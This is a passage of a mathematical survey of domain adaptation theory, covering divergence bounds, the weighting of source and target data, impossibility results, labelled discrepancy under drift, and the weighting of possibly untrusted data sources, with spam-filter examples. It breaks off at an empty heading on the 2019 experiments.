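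Suppose five points lie on a circle, and H contains the empty set and every run of one, two or three neighbouring points. This class has dimension 2. If three points are neighbours, no set in H contains the outer two without the middle one, and if they aren't, no set in H contains all three. But the disagreements between pairs of sets in H include all 32 subsets of the five points, so the disagreement class has dimension 5, more than twice the dimension of H. For instance, a run of three and the remaining run of two disagree on all five points.

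Counting patterns gives a general bound. If H produces at most (en/d)^d patterns on n points, pairs of its members produce at most (en/d)^(2d) disagreement patterns. Labeling n points in every way takes 2^n patterns, which is more than the pairs can produce once n exceeds about 9.3d, so the dimension of the disagreements is at most about 9.3d. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) accordingly uses a factor of 10, citing Vidyasagar, and *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces* (2026) uses 20. Errors of this kind are easy to make. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) recounts that theorists long believed the dimension for intersections of k half-spaces in n dimensions to be of order nk, but it is of order nk·log k.

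Theorem 2 still holds despite the mistake, because it already contains the correct term. The proof behind Lemma 1 uses the number of patterns on 2m′ points, which is roughly (2m′)^d for H and at most the square of that for disagreements. The logarithm of the square is 2d·ln(2m′), which is the term in the theorem.

### Adding a few target labels

Suppose now that some users have marked a few of their messages. Of m labelled examples, a share β comes from the target and the rest from the source. The company chooses a weight w and trains by minimising

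w·R̂_T(h) + (1 − w)·R̂_S(h).

With w = 0 it uses only the contractor's labels, with w = 1 only the users' labels, and with w = β every message counts equally. Theorem 3 bounds the target risk of the resulting model ĥ by the lowest target risk in H plus

4·√( w²/β + (1 − w)²/(1 − β) )·√( (2d·ln(2(m + 1)) + 2·ln(8/δ)) / m ) + 2(1 − w)·A,

where A = ½·d_HΔH(U_S, U_T) + 4·√( (2d·ln(2m′) + ln(8/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

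The first term comes from sampling. Each target loss counts w/β times and each source loss (1 − w)/(1 − β) times, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker guarantee when some losses count much more than others. The first square root is smallest, at 1, when w = β. The second term comes from using data from the wrong domain, and it shrinks as w approaches 1. Both terms appear twice in the proof, once for ĥ and once for the best target model, as D did in the two-dataset inequality.

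To find the best weight, Ben-David and colleagues drop the constants and logarithms and treat A as fixed. With m_T target examples and m_S source examples, the quantity to minimise is

√d·√( w²/m_T + (1 − w)²/m_S ) + (1 − w)·A.

Let D² = d/A² (this D has nothing to do with the empirical discrepancy). If m_T is at least D², the best weight is 1. Otherwise it is

w* = m_T/(m_T + m_S) · ( 1 + m_S / √( D²(m_T + m_S) − m_T·m_S ) ).

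The paper's example uses d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values from its experiments on product reviews, so D² is about 3,130. With more target examples than that, any amount of source data does harm by this measure. At 3,130 examples, the sampling error √(d/m_T) has fallen to 0.715, which equals A, the penalty for using the other domain. With fewer, the best weight on the target data depends on the number of source examples. For 1,000 target and 2,500 source examples it is 0.53, and it falls towards 0 as the number of source examples grows.

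The 2010 paper describes a second threshold, below which the source data are too few to be worth using. The formula has no such threshold, because w* is below 1 whenever m_T is below D², however few the source data. With 1,000 target examples and ten source examples, w* is 0.996, which looks like 1 on a plot, but each source example still counts 43 per cent as much as a target example. In the 2007 version, Blitzer and colleagues describe only the threshold at 3,130.

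The figure of 3,130 also depends heavily on the constants that the authors dropped. With the constants from Theorem 3, δ = 0.05 and the same A, the threshold is at least 336,000 target examples. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the specific number.

Theorem 3 holds for a weight fixed before anyone sees the labelled data. Blitzer and colleagues note that a union bound extends it to all weights but adds a logarithmic term. Feng and Tian describe a simpler rule that weights all examples equally if the estimated divergence plus joint error is below a multiple of √(d/m_T), and otherwise uses only the target data. Up to constants, this rule is never worse than training on the target data alone.

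### Several sources

The company may buy labelled mail from N contractors. Source j supplies a share β_j of the m examples and gets weight w_j. Theorems 4 and 5 both bound the excess risk on the target, and their proofs give the same sampling term,

4·√( Σ w_j²/β_j )·√( (2d·ln(2(m + 1)) + ln(4/δ)) / m ).

(The constants in the main text differ from those in the appendix. The ones given here are those the proofs support.) The theorems differ in how their error bounds depend on the distance between the sources and the target.

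Theorem 4 compares each source with the target separately and adds

Σ w_j·( 2λ_j + d_HΔH(D_j, D_T) ),

where λ_j is the joint error of source j and the target. Theorem 5 first blends the sources into one distribution D_w, in proportion to their weights, and adds

2γ_w + d_HΔH(D_w, D_T),

where γ_w is the lowest sum of target risk and weighted source risk that a single model attains.

Blending the sources can reduce the divergence but not increase it, because differences from the target in opposite directions cancel. Blitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that guesses a person's sex from height. Suppose one source contains only women, another only men, and the target equal numbers of both. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every man is taller than every woman. An interval that covers all the women has probability 1 in the first source and ½ in the target, so that source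 has a divergence of 1, and by symmetry so does the other. Theorem 4 therefore adds 1 to the bound, which makes it useless. Theorem 5 adds nothing, because weighting the sources equally reproduces the target exactly.

In return, Theorem 5 requires one model that works on both the target and the whole blend. Theorem 4 allows a different model for each source, so γ_w is never smaller than the weighted average of the λ_j. Neither bound is always lower. Both assume that each source's examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

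### The sentiment experiments

Ben-David and colleagues tested the shape of the bound in Theorem 3 on Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, always with clothing as the target. They trained linear classifiers to tell reviews with four or five stars from those with one or two. The inputs were each review's counts of 1,600 frequent words and word pairs, so the classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601.

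They couldn't compute the bound itself, so they plotted

√( (C/m)·( w²/β + (1 − w)²/(1 − β) ) ) + (1 − w)·ζ.

C stands in for the complexity of the class, and the distance ζ comes from a linear classifier trained to separate the two kinds of review. In the 2007 version, C is 1,600 and ζ runs from 0 for kinds the classifier can't separate to 1 for kinds it separates perfectly. The distances from clothing were 0.336 for kitchen goods, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. The plot leaves out λ, which the authors judged negligible for this task.

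They then trained classifiers with different weights w and compared the test errors with the plotted curves. The test errors followed a similar, roughly convex shape, and the weight at the lowest point of each plotted curve also gave a low test error. More distant sources led to higher error. With 2,500 DVD reviews as the source, increasing the number of clothing reviews from 250 to 2,000 lowered the error and raised the best weight on clothing. With 2,500 clothing reviews, they found it best to ignore the DVD reviews, and took this as evidence for the threshold. But 2,500 is below the threshold of 3,130, and with 2,500 reviews of each kind the formula gives a weight of 0.91 on clothing, which still uses the DVD reviews.

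The match is only in shape. Ben-David and colleagues admit that their dataset is "much too small for the bound to yield meaningful numerical results". For 3,500 labelled reviews and δ = 0.05, the sampling term in Theorem 3 is at least 11.4, and reducing it to 1 would take about 727,000 reviews.

The proxy may also be too small to give a valid bound. The bound needs a distance at least as large as the true HΔH-divergence, but a trained classifier gives a lower estimate of the H-divergence, which for these classes is no larger than the HΔH-divergence. Blitzer and colleagues used a single C for all the curves. They point out that choosing a separate C for each curve would have let them put its minimum anywhere, so using a single C makes the agreement more informative.

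### The joint error is invisible without target labels

Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate every term in Theorem 2 except λ. Estimating λ requires target labels, because one has to know how well some model does on the target. The paper notes that with enough of those labels, there would be no need to adapt a source classifier.

Suppose the contractor's mail and the users' mail have the same distribution, and 30 per cent of each consists of newsletters. The contractor labelled the newsletters as spam, but the users want them. They agree about the rest. H contains a filter that reproduces all the contractor's labels, and training finds it, so the source risk is 0. The divergence is also 0, because the input distributions match. Any filter must get each newsletter wrong in one domain or the other, so λ = 0.3. The bound is 0 + 0 + 0.3, which equals the filter's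 error rate on the users' mail, but the company sees only the first two terms.

Source labels can be useful even when λ is large. If the contractor had swapped "spam" and "not spam" throughout, λ would be 1, but anyone who knew about the swap could reverse the labels. The bound concerns training that uses the labels as given.

Under covariate shift, the inputs may have different distributions in the two domains, but any given input has the same label probabilities in both. This assumption rules out the newsletter example, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that it isn't enough to exclude all such conflicts.

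Their example puts points at equal distances along a line. The even-numbered points are the target and have label 1, and the odd-numbered points are the source and have label 0. No point belongs to both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially. Let H be the thresholds that assign 1 to everything below some value, and take six points of each kind, starting with a target point. Because the points alternate, the numbers of source and target points below any threshold differ by at most one, and the divergence is 2·(1/6) = 1/3. The best threshold gets all the source points and one target point right, so λ = 5/6. A learner that assigns 0 to everything gets every source point right and every target point wrong. Theorem 2 bounds its target error by 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which is exact here. As the number of points grows, the divergence goes to zero and λ goes to 1.

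The impossibility theorems extend this to every learning algorithm that sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Even under covariate shift, a small λ is not enough if the divergence may be large (the first theorem), and a small divergence is not enough if λ may be large (the second). In each case there are source and target distributions for which, whatever the algorithm and the sample sizes, some labelling rule gives the algorithm a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½. The first theorem requires H to contain something like a family of thresholds, and the second holds for any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs.

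Both proofs use the alternating points and compare two possible worlds with the same source labels. In one world all the target points have label 1, and in the other they all have label 0. The learner receives the same data in both. Whatever classifier it returns, the classifier's target error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, even though each world has a threshold that makes no target errors.

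The same paper warns against reweighting the source examples so that their inputs resemble the target's, though this is a natural repair. Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, while target inputs all lie above 0.9. Ordinary training of a threshold classifier assigns 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, which misclassifies a tenth of the source and assigns 0 to every target input. Reweighting concentrates on the source examples above 0.9, so the classifier assigns 1 to every target input. The learner has the same data whether the target labels are all 1 or all 0, but reweighting cuts the target error from 1 to 0 in the first case and raises it from 0 to 1 in the second.

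Later work found further obstacles. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Many later algorithms, justified by these bounds, learn representations that make the two domains look alike. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which a representation minimizes the objective of many such algorithms but the target error is arbitrarily bad. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) objects to analyses that fix one pair of distributions, because the pair is unknown during learning. It instead puts a probability distribution over the possible combinations of source, target and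 labelling rule.

Ben-David and colleagues defended λ from the start. In their 2006 paper, they concede that one can construct a labelling rule that fits H on the source and is far from it on the target. They argue that such rules don't occur in realistic problems if H is rich enough, because the correct labelling is usually "similarly simple" in both domains. For product reviews, they expect that a single classifier can work well for every product by giving positive words a positive weight and negative words a negative weight. For spam filtering, they assume that users mostly agree on what spam is.

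This is a claim about particular tasks, and it is plausible for reviews. The impossibility theorems also partly support it, because every method needs some assumption of this kind when there are no target labels. But the defence assumes that the source labels were assigned honestly, and the company knows little about its contractor. Someone who wanted the filter to fail could change only the labels and leave the messages alone, and the divergence between inputs would stay at zero. Even a few target labels would help catch this. In the newsletter example, the contractor's filter misclassifies 30 per cent of the users' mail, so the chance that it makes no mistake on ten randomly chosen messages is below 3 per cent.

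## 2009 to 2012: comparing labelled datasets by their losses

The HΔH-divergence ignores labels and applies only to classifiers. It does not suit temperature forecasts, for example, because two forecasts nearly always differ a little and the size of the difference matters. In 2009, Mansour and colleagues extended the divergence to any loss function. In 2012, Mohri and Muñoz Medina introduced the labelled discrepancy, which compares predictions with the actual labels.

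### A distance for any loss

For a loss ℓ and two distributions of inputs, Mansour and colleagues define

disc(P₁, P₂) = sup over h, h′ in H of |E₁[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))] − E₂[ℓ(h(x), h′(x))]|,

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over P₁ and P₂. The model h′ stands in for the unknown labelling rule. Under 0–1 loss, the average loss between two models is the probability that they disagree, so disc is half the HΔH-divergence. The idea is older than the stream test of 2004. Mansour and colleagues trace the A-distance to a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, who called it the generalized Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

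For squared loss and linear models h(x) = w·x, with w no longer than 1, the discrepancy is four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of M₁ − M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the two datasets' matrices of average products of the features. The factor of four arises because the difference between two models is u·x, where u can be any vector of length up to 2, and the loss squares this difference. With a single feature, the discrepancy is 4·|E₁[x²] − E₂[x²]|. If x is always 1 in one dataset and is 1 or −1 equally often in the other, the discrepancy is 0, because the average loss between any two of these models is the same on both datasets.

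To show that samples can estimate the distance, Mansour and colleagues replaced the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the discrepancy between a distribution and a sample of m points from it is at most

2·Rad + 3M·√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

Rad is the Rademacher complexity of the losses between pairs of models, with the absolute value of the sum taken inside the supremum. The triangle inequality extends this to two distributions, with one such error term for each sample.

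They also gave a new bound on target risk. Let h_S and h_T be the best models in H for the source and the target, and write ℓ_S(h, h′) for the average loss between two models on source inputs. Then

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + ℓ_S(h, h_S) + disc + ℓ_S(h_S, h_T).

If source and target are identical and the best filter has an error rate of 0.1, this bound gives 0.1 for that filter. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives 0.3, because the joint error λ adds the filter's error rates on source and target, 0.1 each, to the 0.1 already counted. Either bound can be the lower one in other cases, and the new one requires a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, which squared loss does not. Its last term, like λ, is unknown without target labels, so a conflict in labelling still can't be detected without them.

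### Replacing the second model with the labels

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, removed the stand-in h′. Their distance between two distributions of labelled examples is

disc_Y(P₁, P₂) = sup over h in H of |R₁(h) − R₂(h)|.

Suppose the contractor and the users have the same five messages, which differ only in how many links they contain. The messages with three and four links are newsletters that the users want.

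| Links | Contractor's label | Users' label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not spam | not spam |
| 2 | not spam | not spam |
| 3 | spam | not spam |
| 4 | spam | not spam |
| 5 | spam | spam |

Let H contain every filter of the form "spam if more than t links", along with the opposite of each. The two archives contain the same messages, so any unlabelled distance between them is 0. But the filter "more than two links" makes no mistakes on the contractor's labels and two on the users', so its error rates differ by 0.4. No filter's error rates can differ by more than that, because only two labels in five differ, so the labelled distance is 0.4.

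With this distance, the bound on target risk needs no λ. By definition, R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc_Y for every h in H, and the mismatched minimisation lemma limits the excess risk of the best source model to 2·disc_Y. The joint error λ depends on both how far the domains conflict and how hard the task is. If source and target are identical and the best filter has an error rate of 0.1, λ is 0.2 but the labelled discrepancy is 0.

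Estimating disc_Y requires labels for both datasets. But if a single rule in H labels both domains, that rule is one of the candidates for h′ in the 2009 definition, so disc_Y is at most disc, and unlabelled data are enough to bound it. Mohri and Muñoz Medina suggest using disc in place of disc_Y in practice. However, assuming a single labelling rule excludes the case of the dishonest contractor.

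*Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026) shows that learning from two labelled datasets together is sometimes better than learning from either alone, but that distances of this general kind can't express the gain. Such distances bound a model's excess risk on the target when its excess risk on the source is at most ε. The labelled discrepancy, for example, gives a bound of ε + 2·disc_Y. Up to constants, the best guarantee that any bound of this form can support is the better of the guarantees from training on the source alone and training on the target alone.

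A gain beyond that can arise when several models do well on the source but some of them, such as image classifiers that rely on the background colour, fail on the target. A small amount of target data rules out the models that fail, and the large source dataset then helps choose among the rest. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that there is never such a gain when the loss and the class are both convex, as in linear regression.

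### How closely samples estimate the labelled discrepancy

Let S₁ consist of m₁ independent draws from P₁, and S₂ of m₂ independent draws from P₂. The proof that their empirical discrepancy D is close to disc_Y(P₁, P₂) uses uniform convergence twice.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, every model's empirical risk on S₁ is within s₁ = s(m₁, δ/2) of its risk under P₁. The same holds for S₂ and P₂ with s₂ = s(m₂, δ/2). By the union bound, both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
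2. For any model h, split the difference between its empirical risks into three parts:

 R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h) = [R̂₁(h) − R₁(h)] + [R₁(h) − R₂(h)] + [R₂(h) − R̂₂(h)].

 The outer brackets are at most s₁ and s₂ in size. By the triangle inequality, |R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h)| is within s₁ + s₂ of |R₁(h) − R₂(h)|.
3. Step 2 holds for all models at once, so the largest values of the two quantities are also within s₁ + s₂ of each other:

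 |D − disc_Y(P₁, P₂)| ≤ s(m₁, δ/2) + s(m₂, δ/2).

The two samples need not be independent of each other. For 0–1 loss, the rate s depends on the VC dimension of H, whereas the unlabelled distance requires uniform convergence over the set of disagreements between pairs of models, which can have a VC dimension several times larger.

For two clean samples of the same mail, disc_Y is 0 and the limit on D is again s₁ + s₂. With 1,000 filters, 10,000 messages in each archive and δ = 0.05, that sum is 0.048. If the company found D = 0.1 between two such archives, it could reject the hypothesis that both are clean samples of the same mail. With only 200 labelled messages from users, s₂ alone is 0.168, and D could easily reach 0.1 even if both samples were clean. The smaller dataset therefore limits the precision, and it is usually the one that costs more to label.

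### Computing the distance by flipping labels

The definition of D involves a search over all of H. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) turns this search into ordinary training for 0–1 loss, assuming that H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers.

1. Replacing h with its opposite changes each error rate r to 1 − r, so the difference R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h) changes sign. The absolute value is therefore unnecessary, and D is the largest value of R̂₁(h) − R̂₂(h).
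2. Flip every label in S₁, and let R̄₁(h) be the error rate of h on the flipped data. A filter is right about a flipped label exactly when it was wrong about the original, so R̂₁(h) = 1 − R̄₁(h).
3. Substituting this gives

 D = 1 − min over h in H of ( R̄₁(h) + R̂₂(h) ).

Finding the minimum is an ERM problem on the union of the flipped S₁ and the unchanged S₂, with each example weighted by one over the size of its dataset. When the datasets are the same size, D = 1 − 2·err, where err is the lowest error rate on the union. If H doesn't contain the opposite of every hypothesis in it, one can solve the problem twice, first flipping S₁ and then S₂, and keep the larger value of D.

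In the example with five messages, flipping the contractor's labels gives spam, spam, not spam, not spam, not spam. These conflict with the users' labels on the messages with one, two and five links, so any filter must get one of the two labels wrong on each of those messages. The filter "more than four links" makes no other mistakes, so the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 3/5, and D = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, as before.

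Mansour and colleagues had already noted that computing the 0–1 discrepancy is closely related to agnostic learning, which means finding the best classifier in H when none may fit the labels perfectly. For linear classifiers, this is the same intractable problem that arises with the H-divergence. Linear programming quickly finds a linear classifier that fits all the labels if one exists, but here one exists only if D = 1. The lowest error rate on the union is (1 − D)/2, so for two similar datasets it is almost one half, and the labels look almost random. Trying every labelling is also infeasible, because linear classifiers can produce more than 10³⁶ labellings of 20,000 messages with ten features.

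Konstantinov and Lampert therefore minimise the square loss on the union instead of the number of mistakes. The resulting estimate can be too low, as with the H-divergence. Suppose the search among the five messages had stopped at "more than three links". That filter mislabels one message in each archive, so the estimated distance would be 0, although the true distance is 0.4.

An approximate search can thus prove that two datasets are far apart, because it returns a specific model whose losses on the two differ, but it can't prove that they are close, as the guarantee of 2D requires. A company that puts the estimate into that formula has no guarantee unless it can bound the error of the search.

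Squared loss is easier still. For linear models whose weight vector w has bounded length, the difference in average squared loss between two labelled datasets is a quadratic function of w. Maximising a quadratic function over a ball is the trust-region problem, and *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) points to an algorithm that solves it globally. For other convex losses, the objective is a difference of two convex functions, and the standard methods may stop at a point that isn't the maximum.

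### Learning while the distribution drifts

Mohri and Muñoz Medina introduced the labelled discrepancy for streams in which both the mail and its correct labels may change. Each example t is drawn independently from its own distribution P_t, and they seek low risk on the next distribution, P_{T+1}. They assume that disc_Y(P_t, P_{t+1}) is at most Δ at every step.

A long training set reduces sampling error but includes out-of-date examples, so the learner runs ERM on only the last m. With probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk on P_{T+1} is at most

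4·Rad_m + (m + 1)·Δ + 2M·√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where Rad_m is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on m examples. By the triangle inequality, the distribution k steps back is at most kΔ from the next one. The average over the last m steps is at most (m + 1)Δ/2, and it enters twice, as in the two-dataset inequality.

For a class of VC dimension d, the best window has length m = c·(d/Δ²)^(1/3), and the bound becomes

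3c·(dΔ)^(1/3) + Δ,

where c depends on δ, d, M and the constant in the Rademacher bound. Take d = 10 and Δ = 0.000001, so that no filter's error rate changes by more than 0.01 over 10,000 messages. With c = 1 for illustration, the window is about 21,500 messages long and the bound is about 0.065. Drift ten times slower would only reduce this to about 0.03.

The cube root matches the limit that Barve and Long proved for drift in total variation, so no algorithm can improve on it in general. The 2012 result instead assumes that drift is small in labelled discrepancy. Mohri and Muñoz Medina give an example with two long rectangles in the plane that overlap only near one end of each. If the rectangles extend to a height of 99 in opposite directions, the uniform distributions on them are 0.98 apart in total variation. But if the filters and the correct labels depend only on the horizontal coordinate,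 which has the same distribution in both, the labelled discrepancy is 0. A bound based on total variation would be useless here, while the new bound is the same as it would be without drift.

The bound is hard to use because Δ is usually unknown and the next distribution has no labels yet. Mohri and Muñoz Medina ran experiments on simulated regression data, where they supplied the true discrepancies to an algorithm that used them to weight a sequence of models. Over 50 runs for each sample size, the algorithm had a lower average error than averaging all the models equally or averaging only the last 100. The experiments support the weighting but don't test whether anyone could estimate the discrepancies. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* later gave an algorithm that doesn't need to know the size of the drift in advance and achieves almost the same error as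 one that does.

### Data that depend on the past

The 2012 bound still assumes independent examples, and much real data violates this. Tomorrow's temperature depends on today's, and a spammer who gets one message through will send more like it. Kuznetsov and Mohri replaced each risk with an expected loss given everything that came before. With weights w_t on the past examples, and ℓ_t(h) for the loss of h on example t, their discrepancy is

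disc(w) = sup over h in H of ( E[ℓ_{T+1}(h) | examples 1 to T] − Σ w_t·E[ℓ_t(h) | examples 1 to t − 1] ).

For independent examples, this is the discrepancy that Mohri and Muñoz Medina used for drift. With high probability, every model's expected loss on the next example is at most its weighted average loss on past examples, plus disc(w), plus a term for sampling error. The sampling term grows with √(Σ w_t²), so concentrating the weight on a few examples weakens the guarantee.

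The discrepancy can be small even when the data points are dependent. In a simplified version of one of Kuznetsov and Mohri's examples, a walker steps down with probability p and up otherwise, and each model predicts the current position plus a constant. The distribution of positions keeps changing, but a model's error depends only on the next step, whose probabilities never change. The discrepancy is therefore 0 for any weights that sum to 1.

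Nobody can estimate disc(w) from data alone, because it depends on an example that hasn't arrived. Kuznetsov and Mohri split it into two parts. The first compares the last s examples with the whole weighted past. They estimate it by the largest difference in average loss between the two, and prove that this estimate is accurate up to a sampling term. The second part compares the last s examples with the next one, and they must assume that it is small. If the conditional distribution changes by at most γ in total variation per step, the second part is at most (s + 1)·Mγ/2. A smaller s therefore makes the assumption safer but the estimate noisier.

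## 2019: weighting sources whose distributions an adversary may have chosen

Kuznetsov and Mohri assume that a stream changes little from one step to the next. A company that buys labelled mail from contractors to train a filter can't make a similar assumption about their data, because a contractor may be careless or may want the filter to fail. In 2019, Konstantinov and Lampert used the labelled discrepancy to decide how much weight to give each data source in training.

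### The model and its theorem

In their model there are N sources, and source i supplies m_i labelled examples drawn independently from a distribution P_i. P_i can be any distribution, including one designed to do harm. The learner also has a reference sample of m_T labelled examples from the target distribution P_T that it collected itself or has good reason to trust. Under these assumptions, a dishonest contractor can swap labels or send the wrong kind of mail, but can't read everyone else's data and tailor each message to it.

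Training minimises the weighted loss Σ w_i·R̂_i(h), where the source weights w_i sum to 1. Call the resulting model ĥ_w, and let losses lie between 0 and M. For weights fixed in advance, Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(ĥ_w) ≤ min over h in H of R_T(h) + 2·Σ w_i·disc_Y(P_i, P_T) + 4·Σ w_i·Rad_i + 6M·√( ln(4/δ)/2 )·√( Σ w_i²/m_i ).

The discrepancy term accounts for the error from learning on distributions that differ from the target. Rad_i is the Rademacher complexity of the losses on source i, and accounts for the risk that a rich hypothesis class fits noise. The last term accounts for random variation in the samples. The proof has three steps.

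1. Each source's risk R_i(h) is within disc_Y(P_i, P_T) of R_T(h), so the weighted risk Σ w_i·R_i(h) is within Σ w_i·disc_Y(P_i, P_T) of R_T(h).
2. Replacing one example from source i changes the weighted loss by at most w_i·M/m_i. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to any quantity that no single example can change much, and its margin depends on the sum of the squares of these changes, which is M²·Σ w_i²/m_i. Combined with a random swapping of examples like the one behind the 2004 theorem, it puts every model's weighted loss within 2·Σ w_i·Rad_i + 3M·√( ln(4/δ)/2 )·√( Σ w_i²/m_i ) of its weighted risk.
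3. Let ε be the sum of these two margins. Every model's weighted loss is then within ε of its target risk, and the mismatched minimisation lemma limits the excess risk to 2ε.

Like Theorem 4 of the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, step 1 measures each source separately, so it misses any cancellation between sources that differ from the target in opposite directions.

### The weighting rule

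Konstantinov and Lampert choose the weights by minimising a simplified version of the bound,

Σ w_i·D_i + c·√( Σ w_i²/m_i ),

where D_i is the empirical discrepancy between source i and the reference sample, and c is a tuning constant. (They call it λ.) For 0–1 loss they find D_i by flipping labels, as described above.

They leave out the complexity term because they expect Rad_i to be similar for all sources, in which case the weights would hardly affect the term. That is reasonable for sources of equal size, but Rad_i shrinks roughly as 1/√m_i, so it is about ten times larger for 100 examples than for 10,000. A better justification is that the proof, before its last simplification, has a single complexity for the whole weighted sample, which for a class of VC dimension d is at most of order √d·√( Σ w_i²/m_i ), up to a logarithmic factor. This has the same form as the last term, so a larger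 c can account for both. *A Theory of Multiple-Source Adaptation with Limited Target Labeled Data* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound of this kind.

The quantity 1/Σ(w_i²/m_i) acts as an effective sample size. It equals m_i when all the weight is on source i, and it reaches its maximum, the total number of examples, when the weights are proportional to the sizes of the sources. A very large c therefore leads to pooling all the data, regardless of quality. As c approaches zero, all the weight moves to the source closest to the reference sample. If the reference sample is itself one of the sources, it gets all the weight because its distance is 0.

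Between these extremes, the minimum has a simple form. Setting the derivatives equal shows that there is a cutoff t such that source i gets a weight proportional to m_i·(t − D_i) if D_i is below t, and no weight otherwise. The cutoff solves

Σ m_i·(t − D_i)² = c²,

where the sum covers only the sources below the cutoff. It also equals the minimum of the whole expression. A source thus gets weight only if its distance is smaller than the total score of the best mix.

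Suppose that c = 1 and the company has 100 reference messages, 10,000 messages from contractor A at distance 0.05, and 10,000 from contractor B at distance 0.40.

| Training data | Weighted distance | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| A only | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| All three, pooled by size | 0.224 | 0.007 | 0.231 |
| Best mix: 6.7% reference, 93.3% A | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.058 |

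Pooling everything is worse than using the 100 reference messages alone, because B doubles the amount of data but greatly increases the distance from the reference data. The best mix leaves B out and weights each reference message about seven times as much as a message from A. This mix is only slightly better than A alone.

The value c = 1 is illustrative. For M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in Theorem 1 correspond to c = 4.4, even without the complexity term. With c = 4.4, B still gets no weight, and the best total rises to 0.093. The bound on excess risk is twice that, about 0.19, plus the complexity term.

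### What a small reference sample can measure

Theorem 1 contains the true distances between distributions, but the weighting rule uses estimates from data, which can be poor. Suppose the class has 1,000 filters and the distance is estimated from 100 reference messages and 10,000 from A. With 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee for labelled discrepancies then limits the error to 0.26, of which 0.24 comes from the reference sample. With that much possible error, we can infer little about the true distance from a measured distance of 0.05.

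These errors also bias the comparison toward the reference sample. Suppose A's mail is clean and the class consists of the 1,000 coin-flipping filters from earlier. On 100 messages, each filter's error rate typically misses its true value of 0.5 by about 0.05, and the largest miss among 1,000 filters is about 0.17. A therefore appears to be about 0.17 from the target, although its true distance is 0. The reference sample is always at distance 0 from itself, and with c = 1 its total score is 0.10. The rule would therefore discard A's 10,000 clean messages and train on the 100 reference messages.

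A valid bound must add the sampling error to each measured distance. If s_T is the uniform convergence rate for the reference sample and w_T is its weight, the bound gains a term of 2(1 − w_T)·s_T. Training on the reference sample alone guarantees an excess risk of at most 2s_T. In the best mix above, w_T is 0.067, so this term alone is 93 per cent of the bound that the company could have had without any contractors. In 2020, Mansour and colleagues similarly found that minimising the weighted loss and the estimated discrepancy together gives guarantees that are, in general, comparable to those of training on the target sample alone.

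They proposed using the reference sample to choose between trained models instead. Their algorithm trains one model for each weighting on a fine grid, then keeps the model with the lowest loss on the reference sample. Because this sample is used to compare a finite list of models rather than every model in H, the penalty is of order √(N/m_T), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(d/m_T) for training on the reference sample alone. This is a large improvement with two contractors and the review classifiers of dimension 1,601 from the 2010 experiments, but no improvement when there are more sources than d. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of this order in general. With ten sources and a total error of 0.1 in the weights, the grid can require training up to 10¹⁸ models.

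Konstantinov and Lampert do something similar on a small scale. They choose c by five-fold cross-validation on the reference sample, training with several values of c and keeping the one that predicts held-out reference examples best. If inflated distances make a small c discard good sources, a larger c can bring them back. This is probably why the method can work in practice with such imprecise distances, although Theorem 1 doesn't cover weights chosen from the data.

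Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, showed that a learner with a single source can decide near-optimally how much source and target data to buy without estimating the discrepancy between them.

The problem is harder when the target need not resemble any source. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) lets an adversary choose k sources and the target, and assumes only that some model in H has a low error on every source. The motivating example is diagnostic tools that large hospitals develop and rural clinics then use. The learner has to do nearly as well on the target as the worst model that passes an accuracy threshold on all the sources. In the worst case, the number of source examples needed grows as k·d. A labelled target sample reduces that number only once its size is on the order of d/ε², where ε is the permitted extra error, and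 a sample that large is enough to learn from on its own. The factor k disappears if the learner is compared instead with models that pass on 99 per cent of the sources.

This result concerns the worst case, so a reference sample can still be valuable if one of the sources is close to the target. The assumption of a single good model also rules out a contractor who swaps all his labels, a case Konstantinov and Lampert allow.

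Konstantinov and Lampert's method creates a further risk when the sources keep their data private. If the company sends out its reference sample, each source can compute its own distance from it and report only that number. A dishonest source could report zero, so they suggest secure hardware that guarantees the calculation is correct. But an attacker who receives the reference sample learns which examples he has to match. He could then hide a true distance of up to the sampling error, which is 0.26 in the example above, even if the calculation is correct.

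### The experiments of 2019

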